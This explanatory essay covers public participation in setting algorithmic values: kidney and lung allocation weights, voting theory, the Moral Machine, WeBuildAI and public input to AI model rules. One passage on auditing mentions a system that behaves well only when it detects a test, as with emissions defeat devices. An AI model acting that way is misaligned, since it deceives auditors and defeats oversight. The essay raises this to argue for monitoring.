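Suppose a 30-year-old woman has waited one year and would gain 15, while a 62-year-old man has waited six years and would gain six.

| Weight on years gained | Woman's score | Man's score | Who gets the kidney |
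|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.295 | 0.51 | The man |
| 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.45 | The man |
| 0.7 | 0.555 | 0.39 | The woman |

If a transplant doctor finds that the man has heart disease and would gain only four years, his score at a weight of 0.5 falls to 0.40 and the kidney goes to the woman instead. This is the same kind of correction as the radiologist's. But the doctor cannot determine whether the weight should be 0.3 or 0.7 by examining the patients.

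Congress wants doctors to allocate organs on "medical criteria". Those criteria can rule out a patient whose body would reject the kidney, but they still leave far more people who would benefit than there are kidneys, according to David Robinson, who wrote a history of the US kidney algorithm. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, he recalls that many doctors favoured maximising the total years of life gained because they held the moral view that one year of life was as good as any other. Patients tend to put more emphasis on waiting time, medical urgency and quality of life, according to *A Kidney Transplant Support System for Patient-Clinician Shared Decision-Making*.

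Rahwan's line between disputed and undisputed goals is less sharp than the plane example suggests. A breast-screening programme that lowers its threshold finds more cancers but also calls back more healthy women, so some women gain and others lose. This conflict is milder than the one over kidneys because hardly any woman knows beforehand which group she will be in, and each can weigh both risks for herself, whereas kidney patients already know their age. The case for asking society is therefore strongest when people would still disagree after accepting the same facts and can tell in advance whether the rule will favour them.

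### The formula

Rahwan sums up his proposal as

$$\text{society-in-the-loop}=\text{human-in-the-loop}+\text{social contract}$$

Social contract theorists ask what could justify a government's power over its people. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people can't rely on each other's promises unless somebody enforces them, so it is rational for everyone to submit to a sovereign who will. Hobbes gave this sovereign enormous power, which later thinkers tried to limit. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) compares several of these thinkers. John Locke held that rulers lose their authority if they violate people's rights to life, liberty and property. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the people who have to obey the laws should also be their authors. John Rawls asked which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they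 would be rich or poor, talented or not.

Rahwan thinks some algorithms now have power of this kind, because they control important parts of people's lives whether or not a government runs them. In his formula, the human in the loop watches the system and corrects it. The social contract sets the standard for those corrections, including the rights the system must respect and the tradeoffs it may make. If the kidney program had only the human in the loop, staff could make sure it applied a weight of 0.7 correctly, even though nobody outside the office had agreed to that weight.

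The two parts also work at very different speeds. A radiologist corrects an outline in seconds, whereas Rahwan compares society's part to public feedback on laws and regulations. The kidney rule took even longer to change than many laws. Work on a new version began in 2003, and it replaced the old one on 4 December 2014, after what Data & Society describes as more than a decade of debate and planning. Until then, the program kept allocating kidneys under the old rule, even though its own managers wanted to replace it.

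### Three gaps between values and software

Rahwan names three obstacles to putting society in the loop. The first is that people who are good at spotting moral problems, such as ethicists and legal scholars, often can't state what they want in a form that engineers can build. "Be fair to older patients" doesn't give a programmer a value for $w$ or a rating scale, and the scale matters just as much. If the invented rule divided waiting time by 20 instead of 10, the woman would win at a weight of 0.5.

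Rahwan's remedies include design methods that consider values from the start, and collecting people's judgements online, as he and his colleagues did for driverless cars with the Moral Machine survey. He also suggests measuring reactions on social media, which seems the weakest of the three for health care, since people exhausted by dialysis probably post less about allocation rules than others do.

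The second gap concerns harm to third parties, which economists call negative externalities. Rahwan's example is a driverless car that puts pedestrians at risk to protect its passengers. Kidney allocation can also harm third parties, though less obviously. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) explains that under the old US rule, a young patient could receive an elderly donor's kidney and need another transplant later. Part of the harm then falls on whoever would otherwise have received the second kidney, and that person may not be ill yet.

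Measuring such harms doesn't settle who should bear them. Regulators already make this kind of choice with speed limits, since a limit of zero would prevent every crash but also make cars useless. Rahwan suggests making such choices for algorithms using social choice, the study of rules that combine many people's preferences into one decision. He also describes Derek Leben's proposal to program cars with the choice people would make behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they wouldn't know whether they were passengers or pedestrians. They would pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

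This works less well for kidneys, because somebody goes without under every rule. Without the kidney, the woman would die younger, but the man has already waited six years, so which of them is worse off depends on what is being compared. The veil stops people from favouring their own age group, but it doesn't show which of these losses is worse.

The third gap concerns checking that the system does what society agreed. Reading a machine-learning system's code reveals little, because much of its behaviour comes from its training data. Rahwan therefore wants professional auditors to test its behaviour, for instance by sending made-up applications to a program that selects job candidates. Auditors also need to monitor systems in real use, because a system might behave well only when it detects a test, like the cars with "defeat devices" that passed emissions tests and then polluted on the road.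 Because this is too much work for people alone, Rahwan adopts a proposal by Amitai and Oren Etzioni for "oversight programs", which would monitor other programs continuously and could raise an alarm when, say, the bias in a news feed passes a set limit.

An oversight program needs a definition of bias, though, and choosing one is again a decision about values. Suppose two groups each have 100 people with kidney failure:

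| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with kidney failure | 100 | 100 |
| On the waiting list | 80 | 40 |
| Transplants | 16 | 8 |
| Transplants per person listed | 20% | 20% |
| Transplants per person with kidney failure | 16% | 8% |

An auditor who looks only at patients on the waiting list finds equal treatment, but looking at everybody with kidney failure shows that one group gets half as many transplants. The US system does at least have one organisation run the allocation and another, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, analyse the results.

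### Lippmann's doubt about the public

The journalist Walter Lippmann, whom Rahwan quotes, thought the public was unfit to make policy. He wrote of public opinion, "It does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle." Nobody can be well informed about every question, and even an expert in medicine is a layperson on interest rates. Lippmann wanted the public to act only as a check on those in power, after hearing experts disagree.

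Rahwan accepts much of this but thinks Lippmann overlooked the public's second role, which is to shape the values by which society should judge experts and algorithms. Experts can tell people that exercise is good for them, but they can't dictate how much health should matter compared with other things.

The kidney debate supports Rahwan's answer. An early proposal would have given priority to the patients who stood to gain the most years, which would have shut out many older patients. People at public meetings rejected it as unfair. One patient with an inherited kidney disease objected that healthy habits had kept his kidneys working for longer, and he would now rank lower because he was older when they failed. The experts' calculation of years gained did not account for this argument, which people can make and understand without statistics.

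But people can judge a rule only if they know roughly what it would do, and they depend on experts to forecast this and explain it in plain language. Robinson admits that this gives a lot of power to whoever writes the explanations. A weaker form of Lippmann's worry is therefore still a reason to have more than one group of experts explain the options.

An earlier episode suggests a limit on what the public should decide. In the early 1960s, a Seattle clinic had only four dialysis machines, and it asked a committee of laypeople, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, to choose which medically suitable patients would get treatment. The committee had no clear rules and reportedly favoured men with families to support. It was shut down after a public outcry. Laypeople have a strong claim to help set a general rule but a much weaker claim to pick individual patients, because their sympathies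 can easily take the place of a rule.

### Who counts as society

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society's view depends on whose values count ("standing"), how the designers measure those values, and how they combine them, so there is no single view to collect. The designers have to make these choices before they ask anybody, because even a vote on who may vote needs an existing list of voters, as when men in the United States voted to give women the vote.

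Consulting only the 100,000 or so Americans on the waiting list about the kidney rule would leave out people who never got onto it. Regulators can close a transplant centre whose results are poor, so centres have a reason to turn down patients who might do badly, such as those with nobody at home to look after them. One surgeon told a meeting Robinson attended, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world". Listed patients could all consider a rule fair even if it did nothing for the people centres had turned away.

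Baum also asks about children and future generations. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15 and can't vote. Children can still do well under a rule they had no part in making. For example, the US score for lung transplants reserves close to a fifth of its points for candidates under 18. But people who aren't born yet have no equivalent of the parents and paediatricians who speak for children.

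Baum concludes that these problems weaken the case for basing an AI's ethics on society's views. They do show that designers cannot avoid moral choices by handing them to the public. But they are a much weaker reason to let designers set the weights themselves, because designers would then decide, with even less scrutiny, whose interests count. Baum himself notes that ethical rules fixed in advance raise many of the same problems.

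### Whether anyone has agreed

A contract normally needs consent, and hardly anyone has consented to an algorithm. Locke thought people could consent tacitly, by using a country's roads or owning property under its laws, as long as they were free to leave. Chung and Schiff point out that this argument fails when people can't realistically do without the service. US law forbids selling organs, so a patient with failing kidneys can't buy a kidney instead. Wealthier patients can join the lists of several transplant centres, so it is mainly people with money who are free to leave.

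Rawls considers only what people would agree to under fair conditions. The philosopher Robert Nozick replied that an agreement people would have made doesn't give anyone permission to impose it on them. He has a point, but it applies equally to taxes and traffic laws, which few people have personally accepted. Rahwan calls the contract a metaphor, which is the best way to read it. Patients can reasonably demand a chance to learn the rule and challenge it before it affects them. Similarly, Chung and Schiff suggest giving citizens a period to review new algorithmic rules in tax software before they take effect.

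### Who can change the weights

The US lung score shows what can happen without such a period. Until recently, a candidate could get up to 90 points for medical need, expected survival and similar attributes, and up to 10 for "placement efficiency", which mostly means being close to the donor. In November 2025, OPTN's board voted to raise the 10 to 15 and shrink everything else in proportion, HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* explains. (HRSA is the federal agency that oversees the network.)

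Moving five of the 100 points to efficiency can change who gets the lungs. Suppose a distant candidate has 40 of the 90 other points and a fifth of the 10 efficiency points, while a nearby candidate has 33 of the 90 and four fifths of the 10. The old score puts the distant candidate ahead by 42 to 41. If both keep the same share of each part, the new score puts the nearby candidate ahead by 43.2 to 40.8, although neither patient's health has changed.

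Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups objected that the board had acted without involving patients and against the unanimous advice of its expert committee on lungs. They also cited modelling that suggested more candidates would die waiting. The board used an emergency procedure, and the new weights took effect before the public comment period ended.

The board acted because HRSA had found that more lungs were going to patients out of the ranked order, so the rule people had agreed on wasn't being followed. The patient groups replied that this problem had largely resolved itself. One commenter who works at an institution in the network first opposed the change and later supported it, arguing that expert committees can reinforce each other's mistakes. He may be right that the new weights will do more good in the long run. But comments can do little to inform a choice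 already in force, and neither the patients nor the specialists had the final say.

A board with good intentions can still control the loop in this way, and others may have worse intentions. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists ways to rig the result so that it still looks like the public's answer, such as counting only one's allies as members of society or asking loaded questions.

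The lung weights are public, so patient groups could object to them. But when a company sells a hospital a program that ranks patients for appointments, the company may have chosen the weights and kept them secret. AI Now Institute (2026) makes a related point about countries that run AI on their own servers but can't decide what it is for, because Silicon Valley or Beijing still controls the model's values.

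### What law and elections already do

Many democracies already have legislatures, courts and regulators for settling conflicts of interest. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, argues that broad public participation in decisions about AI would duplicate them and take so many resources that it would cause injustices of its own. He favors making existing public administration more democratic instead.

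Existing law shaped much of the kidney rule. In 1984, Congress made donated organs a national resource and ordered a system for matching them to patients. When planners later proposed matching most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, the government objected that this would violate the Age Discrimination Act. The final compromise gave the youngest and healthiest kidneys to the youngest and healthiest patients, while everybody on the list kept some chance of a transplant.

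In the early 1970s, Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it, which ended the kind of choice the Seattle committee had faced, something no change to an algorithm's weights can do. A public debate about an algorithm can distract people from the option of ending the shortage, because they start by assuming it will continue.

Rahwan would accept much of Himmelreich's argument, since he describes modern states as already being, in theory, society-in-the-loop systems. They disagree about how much existing institutions leave undone. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) expects those institutions to play a large part, but argues that AI's speed and generality strain them. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight common arguments against democratising AI are misconceptions. *Avoid diluting democracy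 by algorithms* (2022) criticises the method, objecting that much AI research, including work that uses social choice to add up people's preferences, treats democracy too superficially. Adding up preferences can miss the reasons behind them, such as the kidney patient's. A tally would have counted him as one vote against the proposal, but at a meeting his argument could change other people's minds.

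Organ allocation doesn't seem to need a new institution, and the lung case is mainly a reason to make the existing one consult people before it acts. Existing institutions give less guidance on the hospital's appointment software. Discrimination law rules out some ways of ranking patients, but it doesn't determine how much a long journey should count against a slightly more urgent referral, and the question won't be an election issue. A national debate would be out of proportion, but before switching the software on, the hospital could publish the weights, estimate which patients would wait longer under each option, and ask patients for their views, including those who rarely get an appointment.

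## Collecting public values and building them into an algorithm

Suppose the hospital does ask patients how its appointment software should rank them. Four hundred people reply, some in one sentence and some in two angry pages, and the programmer still needs a number. Several research groups have developed ways to get from opinions to numbers, and their projects follow roughly the same steps:

1. **Choose whom to ask.** This could be the general public, the people the system affects, or whoever volunteers.
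2. **Choose how to ask.** People can compare two cases, vote on written rules, or rank finished answers.
3. **Combine the answers.** People will disagree, so someone has to pick a method of counting.
4. **Encode the result.** It may become weights in a formula or written principles for training a model.
5. **Check what the system now does,** preferably with the people who answered.

### Weights for kidney exchange

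Many people who need a kidney have a relative willing to donate one, but their body would reject it. A kidney exchange lets these patient-donor pairs trade donors. If each donor suits the other pair's patient, both patients get a transplant. Longer loops also work, but exchanges typically cap them at two to four pairs, because all the operations in a loop must happen at once so that no donor can back out. A program searches for the set of trades that gives the most transplants.

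Sometimes several sets of kidney exchanges tie. Say a patient with blood type A has a donor with type B, and two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. The first pair can trade with either of the others, but one of the type B patients will not get a kidney. A standard program picks one of the tied sets arbitrarily. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public opinion to break such ties.

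They first asked 100 online workers to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age ranked first, with 80 answers for and 10 against, followed by health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9). The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

The researchers then gave each of these three attributes two possible values, which made eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or was otherwise healthy. Another 289 workers saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get the kidney.

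Freedman and colleagues turned the 8,092 choices into weights using the Bradley–Terry model, in which someone picks patient $i$ over patient $j$ with probability $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$.

| Patient | Comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1 |
| 30, rarely drinks, past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
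| 30, drinks heavily, past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The matching program runs twice. The first run ignores the weights and finds the largest possible number of transplants, $Q$. The second run looks for the set of patients $M$ with the highest total weight that still gives at least $Q$ transplants:

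$$\max_{M}\sum_{i\in M}w_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad |M|\ge Q$$

Suppose one of the two type-B patients is 30 and has had cancer, the other is 70 and healthy, and neither drinks much. The younger patient gets the kidney because that patient's profile is weighted 0.236 and the older patient's is weighted 0.070. Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to break ties, because nobody in the survey had compared, say, saving two young patients with saving three old ones.

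They checked the effect by simulating five years of an exchange 20 times. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without the weights. With the weights, patients at the top of the table got a match nearly twice as often as patients at the bottom. The weights mostly affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood could therefore miss out on a transplant because of the survey, while one in an easily matched pair would hardly be affected.

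Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, object to using these numbers as weights. If 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, the young patient's weight is nine times as high, but it doesn't follow that saving her is worth nine times as much. This can matter when a tie involves several patients. The first and last patients in the table have a total weight of 1.003, compared with 0.472 for two patients like the second. With evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, the two patients like the second would have the higher total, 1.998 compared with 1.993. But when Freedman and colleagues tried those evenly spaced weights, the simulated matches barely changed, so nearly all of the effect comes from the order of the patients.

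That order rests on quick judgements. Workers took seven minutes on average, or at most 15 seconds per choice, and nobody told them how dangerous skin cancer in remission is. They also had to choose one patient each time, even if they thought both deserved an equal chance. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that people sometimes prefer a coin flip when one is available, whereas language models rarely do. Age counted most, and its use in an earlier US kidney proposal had already led to legal objections.

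Freedman and colleagues tested the weights only in simulation and don't recommend them for a real exchange. They would want patients, donors and surgeons to take part, with medical advice available. Their study is useful mainly because it shows that the technical side is manageable.

### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

The Bradley–Terry model gives each patient a single value, so it always ranks patients from best to worst, but the public's preferences may not fit such a ranking. Suppose three equally large groups rank three rules for allocating kidneys. Rule A favours the patients who would gain the most years of life, B those who have waited longest, and C the sickest.

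| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each group's own ranking is consistent, but whichever rule the network adopts, two thirds of the public would prefer a particular alternative. If the network votes in rounds, whoever sets the order decides the result, because starting with A against B leads to C, while starting with B against C leads to A. A Bradley–Terry model would give all three rules the same weight, which hides the cycle.

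In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no method of counting rankings avoids this kind of trouble completely. His theorem concerns methods that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking without cycles. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

- If everybody ranks X above Y, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on their opinion of Z.
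- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow's theorem does not prove that there is no such thing as a public preference, though people sometimes read it that way. An ordinary majority vote works when there are only two options. The theorem also doesn't show that cycles are common, and it allows methods that give up one of its conditions.

The Borda count does not satisfy the second condition. With $m$ options, each voter gives $m-1$ points to their first choice, $m-2$ to their second, and so on down to 0. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, suppose five food pantries could receive a donation. Half the voters rank them x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Taking one voter from each half, x gets $4+2=6$ points and y gets $1+4=5$, so x wins. If u and v then close for the day, the rankings become x, y, w and y, w, x, and y wins by 3 points to 2.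 The winner changes even though no voter has changed their mind about x or y, a flaw that a charity could probably tolerate.

Voters could also give scores instead of rankings, although one person's 8 may mean the same as another's 6. Some disputes can't produce a cycle at all. Suppose five people vote on the weight for years gained in the earlier kidney formula, and their preferred weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If everyone likes a weight less the further it is from their favourite, then the median, 0.5, beats any other proposal, because at least three people will prefer it to anything lower and at least three will prefer it to anything higher. Preferences of this kind are called single-peaked. The median is therefore a good answer when the dispute is about one number, but cycles can return when people have to settle several weights at once.

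### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. A session has 13 dilemmas, each with two outcomes. For example, the car might hit a wall and kill its passengers, or swerve into pedestrians crossing on a red light. The characters include girls, elderly men, doctors, athletes and dogs. Awad, Rahwan and colleagues published the results in 2018. By then the site had collected nearly 40 million data points, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022).

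The site's original purpose was to study how people think about such choices. Noothigattu and colleagues, whose group included Rahwan, used 18.3 million of the comparisons, from 1.3 million visitors, to build a program that makes the choices. For each visitor $i$, the program learns a list of weights $\beta_i$, with one weight for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of girls who die. It averages the lists of all $N$ visitors and picks the outcome $x$ with the highest score:

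$$\hat\beta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i,\qquad \text{score}(x)=\hat\beta^{\top}x$$

The system averages the visitors' models in advance because a car has no time to run a million of them. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged weights gave the same outcome as a Borda count of the separate models 98.2% of the time with two options, and 95.1% with ten. This shows that averaging closely matches the Borda count, but not that the models represent the visitors well. In a simulation with artificial voters, the method found the right collective winner 84% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92% with 100, whereas real visitors supplied about 14 each.

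Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, within their final model, all the common voting rules would accept the same winner. By that stage, averaging has given each outcome a single score, which removes any cycles in the visitors' opinions, so the result doesn't escape Arrow's theorem.

One objection to the project is that its visitors were volunteers. A huge sample doesn't correct for this. Suppose that 80% of young men and 50% of everyone else favour some option, and that young men are 20% of the population but 60% of the visitors. The site would report 68% support when the true figure is 56%. With 1.3 million answers, the margin of error would be under a tenth of a percentage point, so the wrong figure would look very precise. Researchers can reweight the answers if they know who the visitors are, but this doesn't help if the young men who visit the site think differently from those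 who don't.

Averaging can also shut out minorities. Suppose 70% of voters care only about waiting time and 30% care only about years gained, so the averaged weights are 0.7 and 0.3. When the two groups disagree about a pair of patients, the minority wins only if the gap in years gained is more than $0.7/0.3=2.33$ times the gap in waiting time. If both gaps are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the minority wins about 21% of disputes, less than its 30% share of the voters. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) finds that, under this method, the shortfall gets worse as the groups' views move further apart. If people exaggerate their views to influence the average and the exaggeration settles into a stable pattern, the majority wins every dispute.

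*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) offers a possible remedy. The program learns how weights vary across the public and draws a set at random each time it runs, instead of using one fixed set. It therefore uses a view that 30% of people hold in roughly 30% of runs. This gives minority views proportionate influence, but it also makes a patient's priority depend partly on luck, which seems acceptable for breaking ties but harder to defend for larger decisions.

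*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* argues that using the survey to judge a car's choices treats popular opinion as moral fact. If most visitors would run over a homeless man to save an executive, that would show their preferences but would not justify killing him. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that philosophers have disagreed about ethical principles for centuries, and a car still has to make a choice. They would use the vote only after all technical options and legal rules had failed to resolve the dilemma. They also acknowledge that letting the program consider gender and profession at all is contentious.

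Their reply works for cases where any choice would be defensible, but not for features that should never influence the decision. A vote can't identify those features, because voters may be willing to use them, so somebody has to exclude them beforehand and give reasons. The program is still a proof of concept, tested on survey data but not in a car.

### WeBuildAI and the food charity

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and sends it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers used to choose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to share the food more fairly, but sending more to poorer areas could mean longer drives for its volunteers.

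In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year building a rule with 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients that differed in travel time, poverty rate, weeks since the last donation and five other factors. A program then learned a model of each participant's views from their answers. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and later saw where these disagreed with the learned models. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

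When a donation arrives, all 23 models rank the eligible organisations and a Borda count combines the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the decision.

On average, the participants gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each member of the charity's staff had about 15% of the vote, five times as much as each person from a recipient organisation. The people who eat the food had no vote because the charity didn't have their contact details, so the recipient organisations' staff had to represent them.

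Lee and colleagues tested the rule on 1,760 past donations:

| | Dispatchers' choices | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The rule did better on every measure, including distance, which the charity had expected to get worse. But choosing recipients at random gave an even lower inequality score of 32, so public participation isn't needed to spread donations more evenly than the dispatchers did. The researchers also didn't compare the rule with one that a single person, such as the charity's director, could have written quickly, so the results don't show that the rule was good because 23 people helped to make it.

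There is better evidence that taking part helped people work out what they thought. One volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't count. The staff discovered that they disagreed with one another, and that volunteers cared less about distance than the staff had assumed. After writing their own rules, 13 participants chose to answer another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the program could relearn their views. People given several sessions do revise their answers, which partly answers the objection about snap judgements. The cases were still artificial, though, because a program generated the recipients at random.

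The answers also depended on how people were asked. One member of staff emphasised poverty and income when she wrote her rule, but travel time when she compared cases. She chose the model based on her comparisons as more realistic. Someone else might reasonably have concluded that the rule showed what she really valued and that the comparisons just reflected habit.

Lee and colleagues suggest that people with sharply opposed views might need to meet and discuss the question before they vote. Some evidence suggests this would help with cycles. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues compared people's preferences before and after organised discussions with balanced briefing materials. Afterwards, the preferences were closer to single-peaked, especially on less familiar issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated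 more effectively. Discussion can be useful even if people only come to agree on what they are disagreeing about, such as how far volunteers should drive.

When Lee and colleagues published their results, the rule was planned for the charity's daily work but not yet in use. Similar software is now in use elsewhere. Food Rescue Hero's platform suggests recipients partly based on how long ago they last received food, and staff make the choice. Ridge reports in *People Over Algorithms* that organisations once in the bottom quarter for donations now receive twice as many as before. She doesn't mention a vote or participants' models, so her account isn't evidence that the WeBuildAI rule was put into use.

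### Public input to language models

A language model's developer also makes choices that affect many people, such as when the model should refuse a request or how it should discuss abortion. In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to help write a model's rules. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 US adults used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own.

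Polis also groups people who vote alike, so the project could look for statements with support in every group. It scored each statement by multiplying its levels of support in the groups. Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200. A statement supported by 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one has 74% support overall, but scores only $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. A statement with 70% support in both groups scores 0.49 and ranks higher, even though fewer people support it. This protects minorities much better than a simple majority vote, provided that the software has found the groups that matter. It also tends to leave out the most contested questions, which the developer still has to decide.

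Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, using the method described earlier in which an AI judges answers against written principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. These results are encouraging about the content of the principles, but they don't show that the public needed to write them, since Anthropic's staff could have written the same ones. Benchmarks also can't test the main argument for asking the public, which is that a company shouldn't choose a model's principles alone.

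The two models were experiments, but Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had added a principle from this research, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI asked the public to judge answers instead of rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

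The 80% agreement doesn't mean that four fifths of the public approve of the Model Spec. Participants never reviewed the document, all could read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts. The model that applied the Spec had also learned from earlier data on human preferences, which may have raised the agreement. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each answer in isolation. Someone could support allowing erotica, for example, without having to consider how to keep it from children.

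OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and the company decided which ones to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience. It decided against allowing political content tailored to particular people, although many participants wanted it, because of the risk of mass manipulation, and it postponed a decision on erotica. The company may well have been right about tailored political content, but it didn't go back to the participants with the final proposals, so nobody knows whether its reasons would have changed their minds.

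OpenAI's project has the clearest link of all these projects to a widely used system, because the Model Spec sets out how the company's products should behave. The public's influence on it was still modest, since people could raise problems but had no vote on the solutions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as something OpenAI is still investing in.

### Anthropic's constitution of January 2026

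Anthropic took a different approach to its new constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access Claude models. The document replaced an earlier list of standalone principles with long explanations of how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic reports that it sought feedback from various external experts and from earlier Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. Willison (2026) counted fifteen external reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy.

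Neither the constitution's credits nor the announcement mentions a survey, a vote or any other public process, so the document doesn't seem to have drawn directly on public input. Some of its values probably match what the 1,000 Americans asked for in 2023, but a match wouldn't show that Anthropic used their answers.

There is a reasonable case for having a few authors write the text. A list of popular statements can contradict itself, and it doesn't cover situations nobody voted on. A few authors can write a consistent text and give reasons for it, which is what the Moral Machine's critics found missing. But good reasons don't give them a right to decide for everyone else. Anthropic could have kept its authors and still asked a representative group about the most disputed choices, such as how much weight to give a user's freedom when a request might harm them.

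The company has published the whole text for anyone to use, and hopes an outside community will develop to criticise it. This is better than keeping the rules secret, but it gives the public about as much influence as the lung patients had, because the patients too could comment only on a rule already in force.

### How the hospital could ask its patients

The hospital needs to decide how to weigh a long journey against urgency, a question narrow enough to handle well. It could ask people, "If one patient has to travel an hour further than another, how many days sooner should they get an appointment?" Each person's answer is a single number, so the hospital can use the median answer without worrying much about cycles in majority preferences.

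Before asking anyone, it should exclude features that must not count, such as race, and set aside referrals too urgent to delay. It could then draw names at random from everyone doctors referred last year, including people who never got an appointment, and keep inviting them until 60 agree to come. Paying them and providing transport would help keep the group from being mostly retired people who live nearby.

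The 60 people would first see how different answers would have changed last year's waiting times. They would hear from a doctor and from a patient who lives far away, discuss the question in small groups, and write down their answers privately. Suppose the median answer is three days. With 60 people, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs roughly from the 23rd-lowest answer to the 38th. If those are two and four days, the hospital has a usable result. If they are zero and ten, it should find out why people disagree before it programs anything.

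The hospital would then rerun last year's referrals with the new weight and show the panel who would have waited longer. If the weight adds two weeks to the wait of people who live nearby but can't take time off work, the panel may want to change its answer. The hospital should agree in advance either to use whatever the panel decides within the hospital's limits or to publish its reasons for not doing so.
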